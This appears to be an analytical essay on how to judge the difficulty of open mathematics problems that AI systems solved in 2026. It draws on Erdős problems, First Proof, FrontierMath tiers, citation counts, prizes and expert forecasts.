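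Also in January 2026, Tao described a trade-off between how much of the work an AI had done and how difficult or novel the solution was. Solutions that AI had found entirely by itself were short and mostly followed a standard technique, and people often found a very similar result in the literature. Next came solutions in which AI had modified an existing argument, for example by turning a partial solution into a full one. Moderately complicated new solutions came from long exchanges between people and AI tools, with the AI supplying key calculations or steps. The most difficult solutions appeared in research papers that people had written by mostly traditional means, using AI for code, references or pictures.

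Tao had many examples by then, and his four groups separated kinds of work that a single total would have combined. But The Decoder reports that he also said a selection effect partly explained why the problems AI solved unaided were easier. Running an AI on hundreds of obscure problems takes little effort, whereas people spend months only on problems they care about, which tend to be harder. The problems AI solved unaided would therefore have been easier on average even if human help had made no difference to what AI could solve, so the pattern was weak evidence that AI would keep needing people for hard problems.

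Litt and Tao both described fairly accurately what AI had solved by January 2026, but anyone who took their descriptions as limits on what it would soon be able to solve was proved wrong within a few months. In April, Price got a proof of Problem 1196 from a single prompt, and in May an OpenAI model refuted the unit distance conjecture. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI, solvers had settled 17 of Bloom's 68 hard problems.

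### The value of answering neglected questions

For some purposes, it hardly matters that the problems were easy. Litt said mathematicians specialise so narrowly that perhaps ten people understand the words in a typical problem statement. Such a problem may be easy. When he wants to know whether some construction exists, a cheap AI system that tried the first obvious ideas would save him several days, even if it were not very capable. He thinks much of mathematics advances when somebody patiently works through examples and notices an odd one.

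Tao made a similar case to Patel, arguing that AI is good at breadth and human experts at depth, but that mathematicians have organised their subject around depth because they had no way to do breadth. He would like them to pose very large sets of problems, let AI make all the easy observations, and then send experts to the "islands of difficulty" that remain. A system that solved every problem of modest difficulty would be very useful for this, even if it never solved a hard one, and its failures would show the experts which problems to work on.

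The number of questions answered and the cost of each answer are the right things to measure for someone who wants many neglected problems solved, but the number answered doesn't show how hard a problem the system can solve.

But a count of proofs can mislead even as a measure of coverage. Tao's essay discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. Solving problems used to be a reasonable proxy for the other aims of mathematics, because a hard problem often produced a new technique that people taught to students and used elsewhere. AI companies have a financial incentive to produce achievements that are easy to quote, and so to pursue solutions without those other aims. Bloom's site already has dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but for a substantial number no expert has volunteered to check them, and several submitters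 say they aren't qualified to check the proofs themselves. These proofs add to the total, but mathematicians haven't yet learned much from them. Tao also worries, in a post that Willison quotes, that people are mining the fruitful open problems "in a non-renewable fashion".

The case for coverage seems strongest where someone needs the answer, or where a large set of answers would reveal a pattern that no single answer could. It is weaker for an isolated question that only its author cared about, even if an AI can settle it with little effort.

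### What a single solution shows

A correct proof does show that the system could solve that problem, with that much help and at that cost. Unreported failures, however many, would not make the proof wrong. One solution can also refute a general claim. The unit distance result refuted the claim that AI could not solve a problem on which specialists had published for decades, whatever the success rate behind it.

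A count of solved problems does not show how reliably the system solves each one. When Adamczewski and Bloom repeated their attempts, GPT-6 Astra resolved Problem 74 in all six attempts but Problem 548 in only one of three. The count also does not show whether other systems could have done as well. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, days after OpenAI announced its unit distance result, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof, but a list of first solutions would credit only OpenAI.

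To estimate a success rate, you have to choose the problems before knowing the outcome and then report every result. Tao's example is First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute research problems they have solved but never posted online. For the second batch of ten, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, using models publicly available by 28 May 2026. Thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

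A problem counts among the seven if any of the four systems solved it, so possibly no single system solved all seven. The contributors also already had short proofs, so known methods were enough to solve every problem. For most open problems, nobody knows whether that is true.

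## Citations, mentions and age as signs of difficulty

Few mathematicians write up their failures, but work on a problem usually leaves some trace in print, such as later papers that restate the question, prove special cases or improve a bound. The number of these papers, or the age of the problem, can serve as a proxy for its difficulty, which nobody can measure directly.

Tao gives a rule of thumb in his caveats on the community wiki of AI work on the Erdős problems. A problem that appears only once in the literature, with little record of follow-up, probably belongs to the long tail of little-known problems on the list that hardly anyone has explored. Tao thinks many of these problems suit current AI tools, but that it is hard to tell which ones without an expert review of the literature, for which his rule is a quick substitute.

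### Two entries on Bloom's site

Problem 652, about the distances from each of n points to the others, fits the rule well. Erdős posed it in 1997, and the main progress before the AI solution was a construction by György Elekes, which showed how few distances a handful of the points can have. With one source and one partial result, the problem would have looked under-explored by the rule, and Aletheia's short solution is consistent with that.

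By contrast, the unit distance problem, number 90, was not neglected, whether measured by references or by partial results. Erdős posed it in 1946 and returned to it in many later papers. He proved that n points have at most about n^(3/2) pairs at distance one. Józsa and Szemerédi improved this slightly in 1975. In 1984 Beck and Spencer lowered the exponent to 13/9, and Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter lowered it to 4/3. Six people contributed to these four upper bounds, and nobody lowered the exponent again in the next forty years.

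All four partial results were upper bounds, which were steps towards proving Erdős's conjecture. The conjecture was false, so no upper bound could have proved it. The best construction was still the one Erdős gave in 1946. Others may have looked for a better one, but someone who fails to find one has nothing to publish. The literature therefore contained plenty of evidence that the conjecture was hard to prove, and much less about how hard it was to refute.

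### How much a thin record can hide

Suppose, for illustration, that one serious attempt in five leads to a publication. Three attempts would then produce no publications about half the time, since 0.8³ is 0.51. Ten would produce none 11% of the time, and thirty almost never. Several people may therefore have failed to solve a problem that appears only once in the literature, but probably not dozens. Since a few failures are weak evidence of difficulty, Tao's rule can still be useful when it misses some of them.

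The one-in-five figure would vary a lot between problems. When the problem is to find the size of some quantity, people can publish every improvement in the bounds. Work on a yes-or-no question may produce nothing publishable until someone finds the answer, so there can be little published about it after just as much work.

A long gap between partial results is also hard to interpret. For almost seventy years, mathematicians knew only that the answer to the Hadwiger–Nelson problem on colouring the plane was between 4 and 7. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey, a researcher on ageing and amateur mathematician, raised the lower bound to 5. The problem was famous throughout, but anyone who counted only improved bounds would have concluded that people had lost interest.

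Partial results can also make a solution look further away than it is. The Riemann hypothesis places certain zeros of the zeta function on the centre line of a vertical strip. Until October 2026, mathematicians could exclude zeros from only a narrowing sliver at each edge. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model then excluded them from an eighth of the strip on each side. It quotes the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the hypothesis. The full proof followed the next month, although anyone extrapolating from the partial results available in September would have expected a very long wait.

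Many papers on a problem may also all follow the same idea. Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers asks whether an algorithm can always determine if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians answered the whole-number version in 1970. According to Leech and colleagues, the rational version stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions by the right kind of formula. The proof that OpenAI released in October avoids defining them. As with Problem 1196, the number of earlier papers was a poor guide to how many different approaches people had tried.

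### The age of a problem and the age of its wording

Reports about AI often mention a problem's age, which is easier to count than partial results. But the current wording of an old problem may be recent. An Erdős problem solved in January 2026 was decades old, but its corrected statement had been open for about a day, so nobody could have spent those decades trying to prove that statement.

The same gap affects other entries whose original wording was faulty, such as Problem 728. Earlier work on them was not necessarily wasted, because a specialist could have guessed what Erdős meant and worked on that. But "open for fifty years" can describe either a precise conjecture that people have worked on all that time or a statement whose wording was corrected only recently.

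*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026), a survey of AI-assisted papers, shows how widely the ages vary. The survey collected 32,944 mathematics papers posted between 1 March and 20 August 2026 and used a language model to read their disclosures about AI. In 1,712 of the papers, AI had made at least one substantive contribution, such as constructing part of a proof. Those papers yielded 717 records of named open problems, of which the model labelled 510 as fully resolved.

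The year in which someone posed the problem is available for 329 of the 717 records.

| Year posed | Records | Share of dated records |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 92 | 28% |
| 2000 to 2025 | 201 | 61% |
| 2026 | 36 | 11% |

The 36 problems from 2026 were at most a few months old when the papers about them appeared. Few people had had time to try them, so their open status was not a sign of difficulty or neglect. Some may have been next steps that a mathematician wrote down and gave to a model. A headline figure of hundreds of open problems solved with AI would include both these problems and conjectures from the 1930s.

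The dates of the oldest problems need checking too. Jin and colleagues list the 50 oldest problems that the model labelled as resolved, but at least three were already theorems: the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948; Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, from the 1950s; and the Erdős primitive set conjecture, which Lichtman proved in 2022. The papers may usefully give new proofs or write known ones in Lean, but they did not settle open problems. Another entry, Borsuk's problem from 1933, is labelled "disproved", although Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai had already disproved the general conjecture in 1993. Presumably the new paper concerns one of the narrower questions that remained.

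Some problems appear more than once. For example, two papers each have a record for a disproof of the sum-product conjecture of Erdős and Szemerédi. The model based its labels on the authors' own descriptions. Jin and colleagues warn against treating the total as a count of open problems that AI has solved. The figure of 510 out of 717 is not a success rate either, because failed attempts seldom lead to papers.

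A problem's age is a better sign of difficulty when the problem is also well known, because many people have probably tried to prove a precise conjecture that has been in textbooks since 1950.

### The problems that papers mention most

Counting mentions is one way to measure a problem's visibility. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Thirty-two were resolved in the six months before the post appeared on 2 December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most in any single year of that earlier period was four.

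djbinder attributes the recent wave both to AI systems and to people who relied heavily on them. Even if half of the 32 turned out to be errors or to have had little to do with AI, the other 16 would still be eight times the earlier record pace.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI succeeds only where nobody has looked. Many papers mention each of these problems, and it would be surprising if a third of them had never been tried by anyone with the right training. The Riemann hypothesis certainly does not fit the claim. Neglect may still explain most of AI's solutions to Erdős problems around January 2026. But AI has now also solved problems that were not neglected, so neglect cannot explain all of its successes.

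The most-mentioned problems even seem to have been solved faster than ordinary Erdős problems. Willems's count of newly resolved problems on Bloom's site implies that at most 28% of those open at the start were resolved over thirteen months. Among djbinder's top 100, the share was 32% in less than half that time.

The number of times a problem is mentioned may predict how soon it is solved without showing how hard it is. djbinder's six months came later, when the models were stronger, and AI companies have good reason to use their best models and most of their computing on well-known problems. A frequently mentioned problem may need more work to solve and still be solved sooner because it gets far more work.

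### Proofs and counterexamples

Part of a famous problem can be neglected even if the problem as a whole is not. Mathematicians who believe a conjecture tend to try to prove it, so almost nobody may be looking for a counterexample. A system that mainly looked for counterexamples could then solve famous problems by doing what few people had bothered to do. The unit distance result partly fits this description. The Jacobian conjecture, a much-studied claim about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, may fit it too. In July 2026, Alpöge and Claude found an explicit counterexample in three dimensions.

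djbinder checked how common such cases are. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results from the past decade. The gap between a fifth and a quarter may be chance. If there were 60 AI results, for example, random variation alone could easily move the share by five percentage points. But there is no sign that AI relies on counterexamples more than people do.

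OpenAI's results from October are similar. Leech and colleagues classify 78 of the 372 (21%) as counterexamples, and most of the rest prove or disprove a general statement. The share is higher in the survey by Jin and colleagues, where 181 of the 510 resolved records (35%) are false conjectures. Those records include many little-known conjectures, which may be more likely to be false because fewer people have tested them. The categories also differ, since a general argument can disprove a conjecture without producing a specific counterexample.

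### What a ranking by mentions can get wrong

Papers can mention a problem without trying to solve it. Many mention the Riemann hypothesis because they assume it to prove something else, and Leech and colleagues note that even October's partial result made many such theorems unconditional. Conjectures that are useful as assumptions will therefore rank higher by mentions than equally hard ones that nothing depends on. Some of the most-mentioned problems may have had few recent attempts because specialists thought them hopeless with current methods.

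Problems also need distinctive names before anyone can count their mentions. "Hadwiger's conjecture" can refer to a question about colouring graphs or to one about covering convex bodies, so a simple search would combine the two. Many problems have no name. This matters most for little-known problems, which might appear in five papers with different wording each time and be counted as if they had appeared in only one.

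Counting papers published after a problem was solved can also distort the ranking, because a solution brings a burst of papers and moves recently solved problems up. The pace in earlier decades may look too slow because later authors often call a solved conjecture a theorem and name it after whoever proved it, so a list compiled in 2026 could miss problems that were prominent in 1995 and solved soon afterwards. But these omissions are unlikely to explain the whole difference, since a past year would have needed 64 solutions from the top 100 to match the recent pace, and mathematicians would remember so many.

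AI is also changing the number of papers. *Q* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that submissions in some areas of mathematics have doubled in less than a year. If much of this growth comes from AI-assisted papers, a recent rise in mentions of a problem may show only that papers have become easier to write.

Lists that experts drew up before the AI results can avoid some of these difficulties, because nobody can add a problem to them after seeing that a model has solved it. METR suggests using the rate of solutions from several such lists, including Hilbert's problems, Smale's and Ben Green's 100, as a crude measure of how much mathematical discovery has accelerated. However, the lists are short, and the experts chose problems for importance and interest as well as difficulty.

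### Importance, simplicity and the size of a field

A problem that isn't hard can still attract many mentions because its solution would matter, because it is easy to state, or because it belongs to a busy field.

The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Understanding it takes only arithmetic, so it appears in textbooks, popular articles and papers by people who have no plan to prove it. A question that needs two pages of definitions may be equally hard, but only specialists will mention it. A simple statement can also attract more attempts at a proof, though many will be by people without the relevant training and so would not count as serious.

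Fields differ greatly in size. Over the nearly six months that Jin and colleagues studied, people posted 3,382 papers whose main field was combinatorics and 167 in symplectic geometry. Twenty mentions of a problem are therefore about twenty times as large a share of the work in symplectic geometry as in combinatorics. Dividing mentions by the size of the field helps to show whether specialists care about a problem. Dividing doesn't help when counting failed attempts, because ten failures are the same evidence in a field of a hundred people as in one of ten thousand.

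Difficulty can even reduce the number of mentions. A problem that allows steady partial progress keeps producing papers, but a problem that nobody can start on may disappear from the literature. Someone applying Tao's rule could then mistake it for an easy problem that people overlooked.

### Rankings made by language models

ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems using language models, which can now compare far more problems than a panel of mathematicians would have time for. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, along with the Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek, compare pairs of problems from a pool of 1,273, and a statistical model combines the results into one ranking. The 6 October edition gives the OpenAI and Anthropic models a weight of 1, GLM 0.95 and DeepSeek 0.90.

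The models judge each problem's importance, which ProofAtlas defines by what a solution would mean, how central the problem is to its field, how far it reaches into other fields, how famous it is and whether it has scientific or practical uses. Difficulty is not a criterion, and according to the site, the ranking does not forecast which problems will be solved next. The fields with the most problems in the ranking also differ from those that produce the most papers. Number theory and arithmetic geometry together have 117 of the 500 problems, while combinatorics and discrete geometry have 34, although people posted about twice as many papers in combinatorics as in number theory during the survey by Jin and colleagues.

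Leech and colleagues count 90 of the top 500 problems as having proofs in OpenAI's October release. This is good evidence that the model could solve problems that matter to mathematicians, or at least problems that language models predict will matter to them. It is weaker evidence about how difficult those problems were. Each result in the release took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. An important problem can therefore be fairly cheap for a model to solve, though the zeta function result came from a different procedure and probably cost much more.

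One could ask the same models which of two problems is harder, but they would have been trained on the same papers in which people count mentions and partial results. A model trained on hundreds of papers that call a conjecture "notoriously difficult" will probably rank it as difficult, while a model trained on only one mention of a conjecture would have little evidence of its difficulty. If the models' ranking agreed with a count of mentions, that would add little evidence, since both would depend on how much people had written about each problem.

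## Prizes, ratings and forecasts by mathematicians

Specialists often know unpublished things about an open problem, such as who gave up on it and why, so one way to judge its difficulty is to ask them. Some mathematicians have indicated how hard they think problems are through the prizes they offer, some through ratings and a few through predictions.

### Erdős's prizes

Erdős offered prize money for solutions to his problems long before they were used to test AI. Adamczewski and Bloom write that the amount reflected his view of a problem's importance, difficulty, or both.

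Paul Erdős offered his largest prize, $10,000, for a proof that some gaps between consecutive primes are much larger than anyone had shown. Two groups proved this independently in 2014. He offered only $500 for the unit distance problem, which remained open until 2026. He also offered $500 for the Collatz conjecture, although he said that mathematics may not be ready for such problems. The prizes did not measure difficulty, since the prime gap problem had the largest one but was solved while the other two were still open.

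The size of a prize could also depend on which answer Erdős expected. A covering system is a finite collection of arithmetic progressions, each with a different step, that together include every whole number. Problem 7 asks whether all the steps can be odd and greater than 1. Erdős thought they could, and offered $25 for a proof that they could not. John Selfridge, who thought they could not, eventually offered $2,000 for an example of such a system.

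In 2026, Bloom chose 68 problems for their interest and difficulty. Many have large prizes, but many have none, and he left out some open problems with large prizes. He and Erdős may disagree partly because mathematics has advanced since Erdős set the amounts.

Comparing the prizes on problems AI has solved with those on open problems would not settle how well Erdős judged difficulty. A prize makes a problem better known, so more people try it and AI companies have a reason to choose it. The amounts also mostly date from different decades, and $500 was worth far more in 1960 than in 1990.

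### How Epoch AI rates problems

FrontierMath: Open Problems is a collection of unsolved problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses to test AI systems. A pilot version with 14 problems appeared in early 2026, and the collection had grown to 50 by the end of July. The solution to each problem is something a computer program can check, such as a polynomial or a graph.

Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik (University of California, Davis) reviews them. Epoch AI sorts the problems into four tiers.

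| Tier | Description |
|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | Someone posed the problem at least ten years ago, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It has connections to broader questions but is not a priority for any large research programme. |
| Solid Result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work solved problems like this. Few people outside the subfield would take an interest. |
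| Major Advance | A typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably learn the outline of the solution. |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know. The solution might be one of the year's best results in all of mathematics. |

When more than one tier seems plausible, Epoch AI tends to choose the lower one to avoid downgrading a problem after someone solves it.

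The tiers describe how much a solution would matter, and only the lowest tier's description mentions earlier attempts. The ratings are therefore only indirect evidence of difficulty, as Erdős's prizes are. The Decoder nevertheless calls the top two tiers the "hardest categories". They may well be harder on average, since mathematicians would probably have solved an important problem already if it were easy.

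*HorizonMath*, a similar collection of 113 mostly unsolved problems, rates difficulty more directly. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) define a Level 1 problem as one that is probably solvable with known techniques or near-term AI, and a Level 2 problem as one that needs significant new insights. Level 3 is for problems whose solution would be a major breakthrough, so it again mixes difficulty with importance. The team assigned the levels itself and describes them as a guide, not an objective score.

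Contributors to Epoch AI's pilot also estimated how many mathematicians had made serious attempts on each problem, and their answers ranged from 2–4 to 50–100, according to *FrontierMath*. In the earlier example with independent attempts, a problem still unsolved after two attempts would have a 33% chance of being easy. The chance would fall to 20% after four attempts and practically zero after fifty.

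The contributors then guessed how long the mathematician best able to solve the problem would need, working full time, to have an even chance of success. Their guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. Contributors generally warned that these might be no better than noise, while Epoch AI thinks such a wide range gives at least some information. That seems reasonable, because a guess could be wrong by a factor of ten and still separate a two-week problem from a five-year one. But nobody can score the guesses, because nobody will run the experiment the question describes.

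Some of the problems probably have no solution that Epoch AI's programs could accept. Based on very rough guesses about each problem, Epoch AI estimates that the share is very likely at least 10% and probably less than 40%, or between 5 and 20 of the 50. For example, a program can confirm that a particular graph has the right properties, but not that no such graph exists. A suitable graph may also exist but be too large to check. Another problem amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, and the conjecture may be true.

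An AI's failure on such a problem is no evidence about its ability. If the upper tiers contain more of these problems than the lower ones, the ratings will seem to predict difficulty better than they do.

### What happened to the rated problems

The first problem in the collection that AI solved was in the lowest tier. It was a conjecture about hypergraphs, which generalise networks by letting a link join more than two points. Will Brian and Paul Larson published it in 2019 but could not prove it then or in several later attempts. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price solved it with GPT-5.4 Pro. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Brian had predicted that a solution would be publishable in a standard specialist journal, and he still thought so after seeing theirs.

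At that time, according to the blog post *Moderately Interesting*, the collection had 15 problems, with four in the lowest tier and five, three and three in successively higher tiers. If every problem had been equally likely to be solved first, the chance that the first was in the lowest tier would have been 27%. The one solution is therefore consistent with the ratings but is only weak evidence for them. By about August 2026, AI had still not solved any problem in the top two tiers, according to The Decoder.

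On 11 August, Epoch AI recorded a solution to a problem that had been rated a Major Advance in the pilot. The problem was to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries, known as the Mathieu group M23. The team that solved it had worked with AI, and one member said it would probably be impossible to sharply separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans, because at the time it credited AI with a solution only if the core ideas came unambiguously from AI.

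In September Epoch AI introduced the label "human + AI" for results in which AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously. Epoch suggests counting these as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories. If the M23 result belongs under the new label, as that team member's account suggests, AI's count for Major Advances rose from zero to one because the rules changed. With so few solutions in the upper tiers, one decision about credit can change whether the ratings seem to have predicted what AI could do.

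Changes to the list also make the ratings harder to test. On 31 July Epoch AI removed a Ramsey-style hypergraph problem, apparently the one that Barreto and Price had solved, because "in hindsight" it did not meet the minimum bar for notability. Epoch AI may simply have been applying its rules consistently, since a conjecture from 2019 would fail the lowest tier's ten-year requirement even if no one had solved it. In March Epoch AI had removed another problem, which had an AI-generated solution, after deciding that no solution to it would be publishable on its own.

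A count based on the current list would therefore leave out some of AI's early successes, probably on the easier problems. In June Epoch AI also stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website. To test whether the ratings predicted anything, a researcher would need the original list and tiers, including every problem Epoch AI later dropped.

### Problems whose authors already know the answer

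First Proof's contributors have already solved the problems they submit, so there is no risk that a problem is unsolvable. For the second batch, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) asked for problems with a human proof of at most eight pages. Before the tests, contributors also had to describe in writing how difficult their problems were, for example by saying how long they had taken to solve them.

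AI solved seven of the ten problems, and for each of the seven the referees judged at least one solution essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved six. Server errors kept it from answering another, which Abouzaid and colleagues think it might well have solved. This may be why *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best score as six or seven.

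For six of the problems, the authors' statements give a fairly clear amount of time.

| Problem | Time, according to its authors | Solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (topology) | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1 (computability) | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4 (geometry) | About two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 10 (operator algebras) | Two or three weeks for a strong doctoral student | 0 of 4 |
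| 5 (equations with random noise) | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6 (lattices) | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |

The two problems that people solved fastest were also the ones that AI systems solved most often. The pattern does not hold for the slower problems. Two systems solved the problem that had taken Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy four to five months, but none made substantial progress on the one that Larry Guth had solved in about two weeks of part-time work.

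The six problems form 15 pairs. The AI systems did better on the problem that took people less time in nine pairs, worse on it in five, and equally well on both in one. Random guessing would do nearly as well, and six problems are too few to show whether the authors' times predict how well AI systems do.

The human times are also imprecise. A referee thought that an expert who knew the right earlier papers could have solved Problem 1 in a few hours rather than several days. Sucharit Sarkar and colleagues spent two or three hours on Problem 7 trying to prove that a certain space has a property, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately.

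Problem 2 was a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands, which are strips joined at the ends with a half-twist. Richard Schwartz had proved the original conjecture after about four years of intermittent work. He thought that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, but that someone who did not know it might need years. The three systems that solved it all adapted his published argument.

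The organisers also excluded some easy problems in advance. Contributors tried each candidate on several models for up to 30 minutes, and those models solved none of the final ten. One candidate was dropped because a model immediately reduced it to a published result. The screening makes the estimates harder to test, because it probably removed many of the problems on which the authors' estimates and the AI results would most easily have agreed.

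In October, First Proof ran a third batch of ten problems, with human proofs of up to 12 pages. According to First Proof (2026), ProofCouncil solved nine, and at least one system correctly solved each problem, leaving aside faults in citation and exposition. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own for $36. A system built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, solved none and cost about $2,000. Results on the same problems varied widely between systems, so a label such as "within reach of AI" means little without the system and the date.

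### Hilbert's three predictions

David Hilbert reportedly made a prediction about three famous problems in a lecture around 1920. Carl Ludwig Siegel, who attended, later told the story, and Constance Reid included it in her 1970 biography of Hilbert.

Hilbert hoped to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because there had been much recent progress on it. He thought Fermat's last theorem seemed to need entirely new methods, but that the youngest people in the room might live to see it proved. He said that nobody present would live to see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning it is not a root of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients.

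The proofs came in the opposite order. Siegel and others had proved that 2^√2 is transcendental by about 1930, while Hilbert was still alive. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994, when the youngest members of the audience would have been in their nineties. The Riemann hypothesis remained open until November 2026, as djbinder recounts.

Hilbert's ranking of the three problems is weaker evidence about expert foresight than it seems. Three problems can be solved in only six orders, so a random ranking would be exactly reversed one time in six. People also repeat the story because Hilbert was wrong. If he had ranked the problems correctly, Siegel might not have remembered the lecture, and Reid would have had less reason to print the story.

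Hilbert was optimistic about the Riemann hypothesis because of recent partial results, which turned out to be a long way from a proof. There had been no comparable progress on whether 2^√2 is transcendental, and he seems to have mistaken this for a sign that the problem was hopeless.

### Judging after the answer is known

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after learning an outcome, how predictable it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known historical conflict and asked how likely several outcomes had been. Those who had learned what happened gave that outcome a higher probability, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

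A mathematician who has just read a short proof is in a similar position. The right idea looks obvious, and it is hard to imagine the many wrong ones that someone might have tried first. The First Proof mathematicians wrote their statements before the AI tests, so the AI results could not influence them. But they had already solved the problems, which may have made some of them seem easier. Sylvie Corteel and John Lentfer, for instance, describe the proof for Problem 9 as not too long "once you know the trick".

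Epoch AI's contributors, by contrast, rate problems without having seen a solution, so they can't be misled by one, but they don't know whether a short one exists. In his comments for Epoch AI, Bloom says he may have to revise his view of a problem's difficulty if the solution turns out to be simpler than expected. Some revision is reasonable, but a short proof can still be hard to find, so a revised rating is a poor substitute for the original.

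Experts can disagree about a problem's difficulty even before it is solved. Romik calls the open status of the collection's problems "a strong, honest signal" of their difficulty. Bloom is more cautious and warns that problems can be misjudged. Romik's claim is at least more plausible for this collection than it would be for a long list that includes problems no one has tried.

Most of these judgments come from very few people. Erdős set his prizes alone, and First Proof had one group of authors for each problem. Bloom runs the Erdős site, chose the 68 problems and sits on Epoch AI's board. If his selections for two of these projects agree, they should count as little more than one opinion. Adding judges who have read the same papers and talked to the same colleagues would help less than adding independent ones, because their errors would be correlated, as those of similar AI models are.

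Even a good judge of what is hard for people may misjudge what is hard for AI. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the AI systems tended to do best on problems structurally similar to published results. A specialist who has never read the relevant paper may find such a problem very hard. Conversely, a problem that is easy for people may be hard for AI. Early in 2025, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* called one problem easy and very standard, but added that OpenAI's model o3-mini might still fail to solve it even though the method was routine.

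Models can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the mathematics. Epoch AI reports that in its first tests, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think sometimes identified a problem as open and stopped working on it.

### Forecasts that someone could score

Epoch AI published several predictions that its board made for the July 2026 launch. Bloom expected people working with AI to solve some problems, which happened within weeks. Romik expected AI to prove at least one dramatic new result within a year, and it proved the Riemann hypothesis in about four months. But he also expected AI's breakthroughs that year to be fairly short proofs and to lean heavily towards counterexamples and rare objects. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not a counterexample, and neither are most of AI's other results on frequently mentioned problems.

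Other predictions were too vague to be proved wrong. Litt expected a burst of solutions to easy problems and then a lull. Bloom expected batches of solutions separated by long inactive periods. Neither said how long a lull or an inactive period would have to last to count.

Sam Payne and Jidong Wang estimated that, on First Proof's Problem 8, a sufficiently advanced AI system would have a 60–70% chance of seeing the right answer and constructing the necessary map, and a 40–50% chance of clearly verifying that the map works. None of the four systems passed. If each had an independent 45% chance, all four would fail only 9% of the time. But three of them relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, so there were perhaps only two independent tests, and both would end in failure 30% of the time.

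The forecast is also unclear about whether the 40–50% assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. If it does, the chance of a complete solution was only about 29%, and the chance of two independent failures was about 50%.

In a better survey, before anyone attempted the problems, several specialists would independently estimate the chance that a named system will solve each one within a fixed budget. They would give separate answers about whether people will solve it, how important it is, and whether a solution of the required form exists. They would also say what they knew about earlier attempts and whether they expected a proof or a disproof. The organisers would keep every answer unchanged, even for problems they later dropped.

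They could then score the forecasts with a common method, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counted as 1 if the system solves the problem and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. If the system solved a problem, a judge who had given it a 10% chance would score 0.81, and one who had given it 60% would score 0.16.

If a system solves one problem in ten, someone who forecasts 10% for every problem gets an average score of 0.09 without knowing anything about them. A mathematician's forecasts are useful only if they beat that score. With 50 problems and five solutions, luck could easily decide the comparison, so the organisers would need several hundred problems. Running the system systematically on a long list of problems could provide them within weeks.

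Such forecasts would show whether experts can predict what AI will solve. Testing whether they can recognise neglected problems would also require people to try some. Judges could mark the problems they think a specialist would settle within a month, and the organisers could pay specialists to spend a month on a random sample of the marked and unmarked ones. That would cost far more than an AI run. But if the specialists solved many of the marked problems and few of the others, it would be direct evidence that experts can distinguish neglected problems from difficult ones.

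## How AI did on problems chosen for their difficulty

Epoch AI asked Thomas Bloom for his favourites among the significant and difficult open problems on his website, whose use as a benchmark he had earlier criticised. In August 2026 he went through the 652 problems then open and chose the 65 he thought most interesting and difficult. These make 68 conjectures, because two of the problems appear in several parts. Adamczewski and Bloom named the resulting benchmark FrontierMath Erdős.

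A problem qualified only if a solution found by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. Bloom set no target number of problems and no upper limit on difficulty. He writes that most of the problems have had a great deal of attention in the past few decades. He tried to choose problems so that solving one would not immediately settle another, but seven concern Sidon sets (sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), and a single insight might settle all seven.

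Bloom calls his choice of problems "very personal and subjective", but he made it before the tests. If AI could solve only problems that nobody had seriously tried, it should have solved almost none of these. Anyone who later dismissed a solution because the problem must have been easy would be contradicting Bloom's earlier judgment of its difficulty.

### How the test works

Each conjecture is a statement in Lean, and a model succeeds by proving either the statement or its negation. Fifty of the statements came from the Lean collection that Google DeepMind maintains. An AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem on colouring the plane appears three times, once for each possible answer (5, 6 or 7), because the original question is not a claim that a model can prove or disprove.

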